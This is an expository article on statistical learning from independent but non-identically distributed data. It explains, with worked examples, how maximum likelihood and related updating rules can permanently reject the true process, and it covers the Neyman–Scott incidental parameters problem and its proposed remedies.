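# Learning from independent observations that do not share one distribution, and how standard inference can reject the truth

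## Independent data and the goal of learning the true process

Statistical inference uses observed data, such as a sample of voters or the results of a drug trial, to learn about the process that produced them. Most standard methods assume that the observations are independent and all follow the same probability distribution. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, two of the most common methods, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating, converge to the true distribution as data accumulate. If the observations are independent but each may have its own distribution, the same methods can permanently reject the true distributions, even when these were among the candidates from the start and the data are unlimited. Xiaoyu Cheng, an economist at Florida State University, has studied this failure and its consequences for decisions in papers from 2022 to 2026.

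### Coins, processes and likelihoods

Two coin flips are independent if the result of one does not change the probabilities for the other. The probability of two heads is then the product of the separate probabilities, which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Flips are identically distributed if each has the same probability of heads. Either property can hold without the other. Flipping a new coin each time, each with its own bias, gives independent flips that are not identically distributed. For the opposite case, suppose a bag holds two coins, one with probability 0.2 of heads and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws one at random and flips it twice. Each flip has probability 0.6 of heads, so the flips are identically distributed. They are not independent, because the probability of two heads is half of 0.04 plus half of 1, which is 0.52 rather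 than 0.36.

A data-generating process, or process, is a sequence of probability distributions, one for each observation, covering both the observed data and future observations. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) assumes throughout that the observations are independent. The distribution of a single observation is called a marginal. For a coin flip, the marginal is given by the probability of heads, so 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, … is an identically distributed process and 0.2, 1, 0.2, 1, … is a heterogeneous one.

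The learner does not know which process generates the flips. Her possible set is the collection of processes she regards as possible before seeing any data. Because the flips are independent, 300 past flips would tell her nothing more about flip 301 if she already knew the process. Data are useful only because they help her narrow down the possible set, which matters because the same process governs the flips she has yet to see.

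The likelihood of a process is the probability it gives to the observed data. For independent flips, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Maximum likelihood selects the process or processes with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives each process a probability before any data are seen. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. A method is consistent if, as the data grow without limit, it settles on the truth with probability one or with a probability that approaches one.

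### Learning a common probability

Learning works when independent observations share one distribution, and the reason goes back to a theorem by Jacob Bernoulli, published in 1713 after his death. He proved that in independent trials with a fixed probability of success, the observed frequency of success approaches that probability. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) describes the theorem as the origin of the idea of a consistent estimator. Bernoulli also wanted to know how many trials were enough. In his example the true probability is 0.6, and he asked for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the frequency would fall within 1/50 of it. A bound that Pafnuty Chebyshev published in 1846 shows that 12,242 trials are enough.

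Bernoulli's theorem is the earliest law of large numbers. In the modern strong form, the average of independent draws from one distribution converges to the expected value with probability one, if that value exists. Most methods of estimation and hypothesis testing rest on some law of this type, according to *On strong law of large numbers for non identically distributed random variables* (Kozlov and Veretennikov, 2025).

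Suppose that a platform shows a film to a series of viewers, each of whom independently likes it with probability 1/3, and that a learner uses maximum likelihood to choose between a common probability of 1/3 and a common probability of 3/5. A like has probability 1/3 under the truth and 3/5 under the rival, so it changes the log-likelihood ratio of the truth to the rival by ln(5/9), or −0.588. A dislike has probability 2/3 under the truth and 2/5 under the rival, so it adds ln(5/3), or +0.511. The expected change per viewer is therefore (1/3)(−0.588) + (2/3)(0.511), about 0.145 in favour of the truth. By the law of large numbers, the observed average converges to this figure as the number of viewers grows.

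That figure, the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution over a rival, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If p is the true distribution and q the rival, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes. It is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are the same. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) base their sketch of the consistency of maximum likelihood on this fact. Every wrong candidate has a positive average disadvantage per observation, and this adds up over many observations.

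Evidence from independent observations adds up fast. With 100 likes among 300 viewers, the likelihood of the common probability 1/3 is (1/3)¹⁰⁰ × (2/3)²⁰⁰ and that of 3/5 is (3/5)¹⁰⁰ × (2/5)²⁰⁰. The ratio simplifies to (125/81)¹⁰⁰, so the data favour 1/3 over 3/5 by about 7 × 10¹⁸ to 1. With only 30 viewers and 10 likes, the ratio is about 77 to 1. A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion unless her prior rules out the truth. If she had begun with odds of a million to one in favour of 3/5, the 300 viewers would still have left her with odds of about 7 × 10¹² to 1 in favour of 1/3.

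This argument is complete for two candidates, but it leaves a gap when every probability between 0 and 1 is a candidate. The law of large numbers applies to each rival separately, so the likelihood of each one eventually falls below that of the truth and stays there. The maximum likelihood estimate, however, is whichever candidate fits best at the time, and among infinitely many rivals there might always be one that has not yet fallen below the truth for good. Abraham Wald closed the gap in 1949. Wellner (2001), in *Some Uniform Strong Laws of Large Numbers*, gives the proof for independent and identically distributed data. It requires that the set of candidates be compact (for a coin, the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included), that the likelihood have a mild form of continuity in the parameter, that an integrable function bound every candidate's log-likelihood advantage over the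 truth, and that different parameters mean different distributions. Under these conditions, finitely many small neighbourhoods cover all candidates that lie more than a given distance from the truth. For each neighbourhood, there is a time after which every candidate in it has a lower likelihood than the truth. Since there are finitely many neighbourhoods, there is also a time after which this holds for all of them.

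In 1774 Laplace proved a parallel result for Bayesian updating. He took a uniform prior over the unknown probability of success and showed that the posterior concentrates around the observed frequency. For 100 likes in 300, his posterior has mean 101/302, about 0.334, and a standard deviation of about 0.027. Bayesian consistency also requires conditions, which the section on Bayesian updating covers.

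### Random and arbitrary sampling

Viewers who differ from one another can still produce identically distributed observations if they are sampled at random. Suppose half the people in a large population like the film with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 1.0. If the platform picks each viewer at random, the probability that the next viewer likes the film is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6 on every draw. The draws are also independent, so every possible record of likes and dislikes has the same probability as it would if each person liked the film with probability 0.6. The learner therefore finds 0.6, which is the right number for predicting the next random viewer. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, notes in a footnote that, in general, an unobserved random variable with the same distribution for everyone is enough to capture the heterogeneity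 under random sampling.

The calculation depends on the random draw. If enthusiasts arrive first, the process runs 1, 1, 1, … and later drops to 0.2, and the mixture probability of 0.6 does not describe any stretch of it. Cheng has in mind a platform such as Netflix, whose feedback may come mostly from one type of user while its future users are mostly of another. Drug trials have the same problem, because volunteers respond to medical or financial incentives and often differ from the patients who later take the drug. In such cases the learner knows that people vary but does not know the order in which they arrive, and she cannot justify treating that order as random.

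Seneta's history shows that Poisson had already described both situations in his 1837 book. In one version of his law of large numbers, each trial draws a cause at random, and that cause determines the probability of success. This is random sampling from a varied population, and it reduces to Bernoulli's theorem. In the other version, each trial has its own fixed probability, and the observed frequency approaches the average of those probabilities. Poisson's contemporary Irénée-Jules Bienaymé missed the difference and thought that Poisson had added nothing to Bernoulli.

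Poisson's result for fixed, varying probabilities is a law of large numbers about the average marginal, the mean of the marginals of the observations seen so far. For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of a single observation is at most 1/4, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the frequency misses the average marginal by 0.02 or more. That probability is at most 1/16 with 10,000 independent observations and at most 1/1,600 with a million, however the marginals vary. By Kolmogorov's strong law, the gap between the frequency and the average marginal converges to zero with probability one. But the average marginal itself need not converge, as Seneta points out. Suppose one viewer has a 0.2 probability of giving a like, the next two have probability 1.0, the next four 0.2, the next eight 1.0, and so on in blocks that double in length. The average marginal then keeps swinging between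 roughly 0.47 and 0.73, and the frequency of likes swings with it.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from*, argue that, at least in social settings, researchers should stop speaking of a true distribution and think instead about a finite population and how a sample is drawn from it. They use an identity due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. The gap between the average of a sample of size n and the average of a population of size N equals the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample, times the square root of (N − n)/n, times the population's standard deviation. Suppose half of a population of a million people have the value 0.2 and half have 1.0, and the sample contains 10,000 of them. The standard deviation is 0.4 and the square root is 9.95, so a correlation of only 0.05 produces a gap of about 0.2, giving a sample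 average of about 0.8 when the population average is 0.6. Under random sampling, the correlation would typically be around 0.001 and the gap around 0.004.

One can accept that identical distribution is partly a claim about how the data were gathered without sharing their view that true distributions do not exist. They allow, though, that such distributions are a useful idealisation for gambling devices.

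### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on its order, so that like, dislike, dislike is as probable as dislike, dislike, like. Independent and identically distributed observations are exchangeable, and so are repeated flips of the coin from the bag, which are not independent. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that every infinite exchangeable yes-or-no sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a probability p at random and then repeatedly flipped a coin with that p. Later mathematicians, above all Hewitt and Savage, extended the theorem to much more general outcomes. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) adds that p can be recovered from the limiting frequency.

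The theorem fails for finite sequences. Barber and colleagues give a counterexample in which a pair of observations is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), as when you draw both balls, without replacement, from an urn holding one ball labeled 1 and one labeled 0. No mixture of coins can produce this distribution, because any coin flipped twice has some chance of giving the same result both times.

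In *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009), David Aldous points out that placing a prior on an unknown common distribution is logically equivalent to assuming that the data are exchangeable. A learner who suspects that the order of arrival matters has therefore already given up the standard Bayesian model. Hutter (2022) notes in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* that a perfect shuffle makes any data exchangeable, and hence identically distributed, though not necessarily independent. But shuffling doesn't restore the model, because the learner can shuffle only the viewers she has already seen, and viewer 301 may come from a different part of the population.

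### Flexible rivals and misspecified sets

A learner whose possible set contains many heterogeneous processes, including the true one, may still end up rejecting the truth. Hutter observes that if marginals may differ without restriction, some independent process fits any data perfectly, namely the one that gives probability 1 to each result that occurred. That process has likelihood 1, while after 100 likes in 300 observations a common probability of 1/3 has a likelihood of about 10⁻⁸³, even if 1/3 is the truth. More data do not help, because every new observation brings a new marginal to adjust. Wald's proof depended on a finite number of blocks of rivals, but here the number of relevantly different rivals grows with the sample.

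The true process may itself be identically distributed. In Cheng's film example, a platform must learn from likes whether every viewer likes a film with probability 1/3, or each likes it with probability either 3/5 or 1. Only the rival hypotheses allow the probability to differ between viewers. The truth is 1/3 for everyone, so there is no reason to expect drift or clustering in the data.

A different failure occurs when the learner fits one common distribution to data that have none. Her possible set is then misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true process. If the first 150 viewers each have a like probability of 0.2 and the next 150 each have a probability of 1.0, she will see about 180 likes and estimate a common probability of about 0.6. That estimate is wrong for every viewer in the sample and of little use for predicting the next one. Maximum likelihood cannot reject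 the true process in this case, because it was never a candidate. She can enlarge the possible set until it contains the true process, but the larger set may also contain flexible rivals that can achieve a higher likelihood.

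## Why maximum likelihood can reject the true process

In the film example, the true probability of a like is 1/3 for every viewer, while in the rival processes it is either 3/5 or 1 for each viewer, in any pattern. Suppose the platform uses maximum likelihood updating, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defined in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. This rule keeps only the processes with the highest likelihood.

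### The likelihood calculation

If 100 of 300 viewers liked the film, the probability of this exact record under the true process is (1/3)¹⁰⁰ × (2/3)²⁰⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸³.

The likelihood is a product with one factor per viewer, so the platform can find the best rival by choosing each viewer's like probability separately. For a viewer who liked the film, the factor is the like probability, so 1 is better than 3/5. For a viewer who disliked it, the factor is the dislike probability, which is 0 in the first case and 2/5 in the second, so 3/5 is better. The best rival therefore gives a like probability of 1 to each of the 100 viewers who liked the film and 3/5 to each of the 200 who did not. Its likelihood is 1¹⁰⁰ × (2/5)²⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸⁰, which is 2,200 times the likelihood of the truth.

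Each like multiplies the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true process's by 3 (1 divided by 1/3), and each dislike multiplies it by 3/5 (2/5 divided by 2/3). If one in three viewers likes the item, every three viewers multiply the ratio by 3 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 1.08, so after N viewers it is 1.08^(N/3).

The like rate in a real sample will differ somewhat from 1/3, and the true process still has the higher likelihood if the rate falls below about 31.7 percent. A rate that low is quite likely in a small sample and almost impossible in a large one.

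| Viewers | Rival's likelihood ÷ truth's, at a like rate of exactly 1/3 | Probability that the truth has the higher likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 | 43% |
| 300 | 2,200 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 3 × 10³³ | 3% |
| 30,000 | 10³³⁴ | about 2 in a billion |

So a platform with 30 viewers has a fair chance of keeping the true process, while one with 30,000 has practically none. By the law of large numbers, the like rate eventually stays above 31.7 percent for good, and from then on the platform always rejects the true process.

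The processes that maximum likelihood keeps agree about the past viewers but can differ about later ones. In all of them, each future viewer likes the film with probability at least 3/5, so no mixture of them gives a future viewer a probability of 1/3. A platform that acts on them will promote the film too aggressively.

### The general condition

Let the truth be a like probability of p for every viewer, and let the rivals give each viewer any probability from l to u, where p is below l. The best rival uses u for every like and l for every dislike. As the sample grows, its average log-likelihood advantage over the truth per viewer converges to

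p·ln(u/p) + (1−p)·ln((1−l)/(1−p)).

The first term is the rival's gain on likes, and the negative second term is its loss on dislikes. If their sum is positive, maximum likelihood eventually rejects the truth for good. In the film example the sum is 0.3662 − 0.3405 = 0.0257. Only the endpoints l and u affect the result, so it doesn't matter whether the rivals can also use the values between them. Cheng's 2022 version of the example allows any value from 0.6 to 1 and has the same result.

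The failure does not depend on a like probability of exactly 1, which conflicts with the assumption in Cheng's formal results that every possible process gives every outcome a positive probability. With l = 3/5 and p = 1/3, the condition reduces to u > 25/27, or about 0.926. If the highest rival probability, u, is 0.95, the best rival still leads the truth by 13 to 1 after 300 viewers with 100 likes, and by about 10¹¹ to 1 after 3,000 viewers with 1,000 likes. If u is 0.9, the truth leads by 17 to 1 at 300 viewers, and its lead grows with more viewers.

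Whether maximum likelihood rejects the truth also depends on the true common probability p. If the rivals' values are 3/5 and 1, it does so only when p is above about 0.318, so the film example is a fairly close call. Had p been 0.3, with 90 likes among 300 viewers, the truth's likelihood would have been about 9,500 times that of the best rival. With p at 0.4 and 120 likes, the best rival's likelihood would have been about 10¹⁶ times the truth's. The learner does not know p, so she may not be able to tell from her possible set alone whether maximum likelihood is safe.

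### One free choice per observation

The rival wins because the platform chooses it after seeing the data, with a separate choice for each viewer. The size of this advantage comes out if one rewrites the condition. The best rival's average advantage equals

ln(1 + u − l) − D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true coin and a single fixed coin with like probability u/(1 + u − l). In the film example, that fixed coin has probability 5/7, which is a bad fit to a like rate of 1/3, and D is 0.311. The other term is ln 1.4, or 0.336. In other words, the best rival has the likelihood of a poor common coin, multiplied by 1.4 for every viewer. The 1.4 is what the platform gains by picking 3/5 or 1 after seeing the response, and here it is slightly more than enough to make up for the bad fit.

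The probabilities that a single process gives to all possible records must add up to 1. But if we give each possible record of 300 responses the likelihood of whichever rival fits it best, the total is 1.4³⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁴³. A likelihood comparison that treats these numbers as if they came from one process gives the rivals a very large unfair advantage.

The ratio of 2,200 would be strong evidence against the truth if someone had written down the winning pattern of 3/5s and 1s before the viewers responded. When the truth generates the data, the expected likelihood ratio of any fixed rival to the truth is 1, so by Markov's inequality the ratio reaches 2,200 with probability at most 1 in 2,200. But the platform searched through 2³⁰⁰ patterns to find this one, and after such a search a ratio this large is unremarkable.

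The rival would lose its lead if the platform had to stick with its choice. Suppose the platform froze the winning pattern after 300 viewers and gave every later viewer a probability of 3/5. The truth gains 0.145 per viewer over a common probability of 3/5, so it would be ahead again after about 53 more viewers. Every fixed rival extended this way eventually loses. But maximum likelihood makes a new selection after each viewer, and after 353 viewers it selects a different pattern that fits all 353.

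This is overfitting, a long-known problem with maximizing likelihood. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, quotes the statistician George Barnard's 1972 remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Hutter's perfectly fitting process is such a hypothesis. Cheng's rivals are much less flexible. They all give every viewer a like probability of at least 3/5, so each of the 200 dislikes has a probability of at most 2/5 under them, yet the best of them still has a higher likelihood than the truth. Cheng also connects the example to a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott found in 1948, in which the number of unknowns grows with the sample. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) describes this situation as common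 in panel and network data.

### The typicality principle

The winning rival fits the total number of likes badly. It gives 100 viewers a like probability of 1 and 200 viewers a like probability of 3/5, so the expected number of likes is 100 + 120 = 220. The observed number is 100, the lowest possible under this process, and it occurs only if all 200 viewers with probability 3/5 dislike the film. Under the true process, 100 is both the expected and the most probable number of likes. The other rivals also fit badly. Even if every viewer has the lowest probability these rivals allow, 3/5, the chance of 100 or fewer likes is only about 10⁻²⁰.

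Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of check into a general rule in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*. Under this principle, a hypothesis is unwarranted if the observed data are sufficiently atypical of the data it would produce. They see this as a correction to the law of likelihood, under which data support whichever hypothesis gives them the higher probability. They point out that a model that overfits or degenerates can have a high likelihood even though the data look nothing like a sample from it.

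Their formal version uses a typicality measure between 0 and 1. The measure must be calibrated, meaning that if a hypothesis about the exact parameter value is true, the measure is 0.05 or below with probability at most 0.05, and likewise for every other level. A broader hypothesis is as typical as its most typical member, so rejecting it requires rejecting every member. In the film example, a learner who tested with the number of likes would reject the whole family of rivals at any ordinary level and keep the truth.

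For estimation, Jiang and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood plus a penalty term, which is the logarithm of a p-value from a goodness-of-fit test multiplied by a weight λ. One of their examples, from the statistician Charles Stein, has one unknown per observation, like the film example. Each observation is normal with variance 1 and its own unknown mean, and the goal is to estimate the length of the vector of means (the square root of the sum of their squares). Maximum likelihood uses each observation as the estimate of its mean, so noise inflates the estimated length. In a simulation with a true length of about 12.65, the maximum likelihood estimate was about 15.9, while the penalised estimate with λ = 10 was about 12.4.

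The principle depends on what counts as atypical. It cannot mean improbable, since the true process gives the actual record of 300 responses a probability of only about 10⁻⁸³. The most probable record under the truth is 300 dislikes, which would be atypical of a film that a third of viewers like. Jiang and colleagues concede in a footnote that all data are atypical in some sense, and answer that one can still define useful measures. They are right, but someone has to choose the measure. The number of likes is an obvious choice in the film example, but a test that checked only whether the viewers with probability 1 had liked the film would find nothing wrong with the winning rival. Someone also has to choose λ, as they acknowledge.

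A more basic objection concerns the form of the argument. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues that modus tollens has no probabilistic counterpart. If a hypothesis rules out an observation that then occurs, the hypothesis is false, but if it only makes the observation very improbable, nothing follows about whether the hypothesis is probable. For Sober, an observation can only favour one hypothesis over another. On this view, it is a mistake to reject the winning rival just because 100 likes would be very improbable under it. Keith Widaman of the University of California at Riverside, replying to other critics, defends modus tollens in statistics even in probabilistic form.

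Sober's objection is strongest when no better hypothesis is available. In the film example the truth is available, and the number of likes strongly favours it over the rival that has the higher likelihood on the full record. The probability of exactly 100 likes is about 5 percent under the truth and about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁰ under the rival. A defender of likelihood can answer that the full record contains more information than the total, which would be a good reason to prefer the rival if both hypotheses had been fixed in advance. But the platform used the order of the responses to construct the rival, so a close match with that order is no evidence for it.

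Likelihoodists are unlikely to accept that reply, because they hold that once the data are in, it does not matter what other data might have occurred, as an excerpt from Mayo's work on Error Statistics (2019) explains. A p-value depends on such unobserved data. Jiang and colleagues accept this conflict. They also describe a variant that respects the likelihood principle and keeps the error guarantees, though it may be much less precise. But a learner who refuses to consider what other data the winning rival could have produced cannot notice that the rival's expected number of likes was 220. The film example is therefore a good reason to give up strict likelihoodism, at least when the candidates can vary with every observation.

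### Less drastic likelihood rules

Maximum likelihood discards every candidate except those with the highest likelihood, but Cheng notes that two more lenient rules from the literature on decisions with sets of probabilities can also reject the true process.

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses a likelihood-ratio rule. After each observation, the learner tests every candidate again and keeps those whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest one. In the film example, a smaller α delays rejection of the true process but doesn't prevent it, because the rival's likelihood advantage grows exponentially. At a like rate of 1/3, the learner rejects the true process after about 90 viewers if α is 0.1, about 270 if α is 0.001, and about 540 if α is one in a million.

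Epstein and Schneider prove a convergence theorem for a setting in which some features of the process stay fixed and others vary in ways the learner does not try to learn. Under their conditions, beliefs settle on the value of the fixed features that gives the data the highest likelihood when the varying features are chosen separately to make each outcome as likely as possible. That value need not be the true one. The film example meets the conditions with 0.95 in place of 1, and beliefs settle on the wrong answer.

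The same can happen in Epstein and Schneider's own example of a series of urns with five balls each. A coin toss at the start decides whether one ball in every urn is black or white, and a new administrator chooses the other four for each urn, with at least one of each colour. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls, so that each draw is black with probability 3/5. After 60 black draws in 100, the best explanation with a black coin ball has a likelihood (4/3)²⁰ ≈ 315 times that of the best explanation with a white one. The learner becomes certain that the coin ball is black. Both colours are compatible with a long-run frequency of 3/5, and the white ball is eliminated because the other balls can be chosen separately for each draw to fit the data. Epstein and Schneider present this elimination as the reason the learner can learn at all, and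 they are right that without it both colours would remain possible.

The other rule is relative maximum likelihood, from Cheng (2019), *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*. The learner replaces each candidate with a mixture that puts weight α on a maximum likelihood candidate and 1 − α on the original, then applies Bayes' rule to each mixture. Setting α = 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, which keeps every candidate, and α = 1 gives maximum likelihood updating.

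Any α below 1 keeps every candidate in the mix, but Bayes' rule can still shift almost all the weight away from the truth. Suppose α is only 0.1, so that one mixture gives the truth a weight of 0.9 and the best rival 0.1. After 300 viewers with 100 likes, the rival's likelihood is 2,200 times the truth's, and the weight on the truth falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 220), or about 0.4 percent. The lowest probability of a like that the learner considers possible for the next viewer is then about 0.599, almost the same as under maximum likelihood. Any positive α eventually has this result.

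### The identical case

If all candidates are identically distributed, the rivals have a single common value, so u = l. Then ln(1 + u − l) = ln 1 = 0, and only the penalty for a bad fit remains. On average, the log-likelihood of the truth increases relative to that of every rival, as in the standard consistency argument.

If all viewers share the same like probability q and the observed like rate is f, the average log-likelihood per viewer is a term that depends only on f, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f and q. The candidate with the highest likelihood is therefore the one whose q is closest to f in this sense. Cheng notes that this agreement between maximising likelihood and matching the observed frequency makes the failure of maximum likelihood easy to overlook. When candidates give viewers different probabilities, the two criteria can favour different candidates, and only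 frequency matching, which Cheng develops into the empirical distribution method, still keeps the true process.

Even a little sharing of probabilities between viewers can be enough for maximum likelihood to favor the truth. Suppose that the viewers come in couples, and the platform knows that both partners have the same probability of liking the film. The rivals can still give each couple either 3/5 or 1, which leaves 150 free choices for 300 viewers. If both partners like the film, the best rival gives them probability 1, and its likelihood is 9 times that of the truth. If only one does, the rival must use 3/5, and the ratio is 0.24 to 2/9, or 1.08. If neither does, the ratio is 0.16 to 4/9, or 0.36. Under the truth these three cases have probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so the rival's expected log-likelihood advantage is (1/9)(2.197) + (4/9)(0.077) − (4/9)(1.022), or about −0.176 per couple.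 If the responses of the 150 couples are close to these proportions, the likelihood of the truth is about 3 × 10¹¹ times that of the best rival.

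## The Neyman–Scott problem, where unknowns multiply with the data

Maximum likelihood can also fail when the learner is estimating a number rather than choosing between hypotheses. Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, considered an instrument that measures many quantities, a few times each. The error variance is the same for every measurement, but each quantity has its own unknown true value. The maximum likelihood estimate of the error variance stays too low, no matter how many quantities the instrument measures.

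### Two readings per object

Suppose a scale weighs each of n objects twice. Each reading is the object's true weight plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ². The learner knows neither σ² nor any of the weights.

Whatever the variance, the likelihood is highest when each object's weight is set to the average of its two readings, because the average minimises the sum of squared deviations. If the readings differ by d, each is d/2 from the average, so their squared deviations add up to d²/2. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the total of these sums over all n objects divided by the 2n readings, which equals the average of d²/4. Since d is the difference between two independent errors, d² has mean 2σ². By the law of large numbers, the estimate converges to 2σ²/4, or half the true variance.

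Suppose the true variance is 4, so that a typical error is 2 grams, and five objects give these readings:

| Object | Readings (g) | Average | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51, 52 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 20, 19 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 33, 35 | 34 | 2 |
| D | 78, 75 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| E | 40, 45 | 42.5 | 12.5 |

The last column adds up to 20, and dividing by the 10 readings gives an estimate of 2. The squared differences average 8, as a variance of 4 predicts, so the low estimate is not due to an unlucky sample. It is low because the average of two readings is usually closer to them than the true weight is. If object E's true weight is 40 grams, the squared deviations from it are 0 and 25, which add up to 25, twice the 12.5 in the table.

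More objects make the estimate more stable but no more accurate. With 10,000 objects it would almost certainly lie between 1.9 and 2.1. With J readings per object, the expected sum of squared deviations is (J − 1)σ² around the object's average reading and Jσ² around its true weight. The estimate therefore converges to (J − 1)/J of the true variance, which is two thirds for three readings and 90 percent for ten.

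### Structural and incidental parameters

Neyman and Scott call a parameter structural if it appears in the distributions of infinitely many observations, and incidental if it appears in those of only finitely many. The error variance is structural, and each object's weight is incidental because only two readings depend on it. At most the structural parameters can be estimated consistently. Maximum likelihood estimates both kinds together, and the errors in the weights distort the variance estimate because they don't shrink as more objects are weighed.

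In the film example, each viewer's probability of liking the film is an incidental parameter under the rival hypothesis, and which hypothesis is true is the structural question. Fitting the incidental parameters to the data again favours a wrong answer to the structural question. On typical data from the scale, the best-fitting process has about twice the likelihood of the true process after one object, four times after two, and 10³⁰ times after 100.

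The scale's owner, however, can correct her estimate by doubling it, because it is wrong by a known factor that does not depend on the weights. The platform cannot undo its error this way, because it has discarded a hypothesis.

This contrast depends partly on the question. If the owner had asked only whether the variance is 4, the true value, or 2, maximum likelihood would have chosen 2, by about 2.6 to 1 on the five objects in the table and by about 2 × 10⁸ to 1 on 100 typical objects. The bias can thus make maximum likelihood reject the true value when a rival lies in the direction of the bias. If the rival had been 1 instead of 2, maximum likelihood would have kept 4, because the bias is too small to make 1 the better fit.

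Maximum likelihood can be consistent even when there are incidental parameters. Neyman and Scott also discuss an astronomer who estimates a star's radial velocity from many photographic plates, each with its own unknown precision. The velocity is structural and the precisions are incidental. The maximum likelihood estimate of the velocity is consistent, because misjudging a plate's precision does not push the estimate up or down. But it gives too much weight to plates with few measurements, which makes its variance higher than necessary. Neyman and Scott found this more surprising than the bias. If half the plates have 3 measurements and half have 10, and all the measurements are equally precise, the maximum likelihood estimate's variance in large samples is about 14 percent higher than that of an estimate they propose.

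### What each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to take more readings of each object, but reducing the bias to 1 percent takes 100 readings per object. An economist with five years of data on each of 10,000 firms can't go back and collect more.

The second remedy is to use only the differences within pairs. Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, divides each difference by √2. The scaled differences all have mean zero and variance σ², whatever the objects weigh, so they are identically distributed. The maximum likelihood estimate of σ² from these differences is consistent, and it equals 4 for the five objects above. This works because the error is added to the weight and has the same variance for both readings. If the error grew with the weight, the differences would still depend on the weights.

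Neyman and Scott tried to generalise this correction. Their method starts from the equation that maximum likelihood solves for the structural parameter, with the fitted incidental parameters inserted. At the true variance, each object's contribution to this equation should average zero, but it averages −1/(2σ²). Subtracting that term gives the right estimate. The method requires that the term not depend on the incidental parameters, and Neyman and Scott point out that it sometimes does.

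The correction also requires at least two observations per incidental parameter. With a single reading per object, the fitted weight equals the reading, which leaves nothing from which to estimate the error, and the corrected equation reduces to 0 = 0. No other method can estimate the error variance from such data, because different error variances can produce the same distribution of readings. For example, if all objects weigh the same and the error variance is 4, single readings have the same distribution as if the weights were normally distributed around that common weight with variance 3 and the error variance were 1. The film example also has one observation per unknown, so a platform cannot cancel a viewer's like probability by comparing two of her responses.

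A third remedy treats the true values as random. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Presence of Infinitely Many Incidental Parameters*, assume that the incidental parameters are independent draws from one unknown distribution. They prove that, under the usual regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate of the structural parameter then converges to the truth with probability one. The learner also recovers the distribution of the incidental parameters without assuming a particular shape for it. If the weights come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the estimate for the five objects is again 4.

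Like random sampling of viewers, this assumption makes the data identically distributed again, and it fails if heavy objects come first and light ones later. In economics the objection usually concerns explanatory variables. The approach requires individual effects to be uncorrelated with the included variables, an assumption that *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004) calls "unpalatable". For example, a study of wages and schooling would have to assume that unobserved ability is unrelated to years of schooling.

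Fan, Tang and Shi (2018), in *Partial Consistency with Sparse Incidental Parameters*, make a different assumption, which works even with one observation per unknown. They study a regression in which each observation may be shifted by its own amount, but all except a vanishing share of the shifts are zero. A penalty on nonzero shifts keeps the learner from fitting every observation with its own shift. The estimated regression coefficients are then consistent, but the nonzero shifts cannot be estimated consistently even if the coefficients are known. Their motivating example comes from genetics, where most of the millions of variants that researchers might test for an association with a single gene's expression have none.

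The typicality penalty of Jiang and colleagues is another way to correct the variance estimate. In their simulation with 100 pairs and a true variance of 1, the likelihood peaks near 0.5, and a stronger penalty moves the estimate towards 1. But the test behind the penalty already relies on the correction, because it compares the sum of squared deviations with a chi-square distribution that has 100 degrees of freedom, one per pair, although there are 200 readings. Someone who knows that 100 is the right number can correct the variance without a penalty.

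### Whether the method or the model is at fault

Spanos argues that the example is no evidence against maximum likelihood, because the model is ill-defined: its number of parameters grows with the sample, and the method was never meant for such models. Declaring the weights to be of no interest does not help, since σ² is defined as the variation around them and the learner has only two readings to estimate each weight. In Spanos's view, the method's failure to produce a consistent estimate "should count in its favor", as a warning that the data are insufficient for the model. Spanos recommends rewriting the model in terms of the differences between each weight's two readings and then applying maximum likelihood.

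Neyman and Scott had already considered a milder version of this objection, that the bias is trivial because anyone can correct it. They replied that this was "undoubtedly true but beside the point", because the corrected estimate is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate.

Le Cam (1990), in *Maximum Likelihood*, calls the example disturbing because nothing in it looks pathological. The distributions are normal and the likelihood has no infinite peaks. Yet maximum likelihood gives the right answer from the differences and only half of it from the full data, which contain more information. Le Cam asks those who blame the number of parameters how many is too many. An entirely unknown distribution has infinitely many parameters, but its maximum likelihood estimate, the observed distribution of the sample, is good when the observations are independent and identically distributed.

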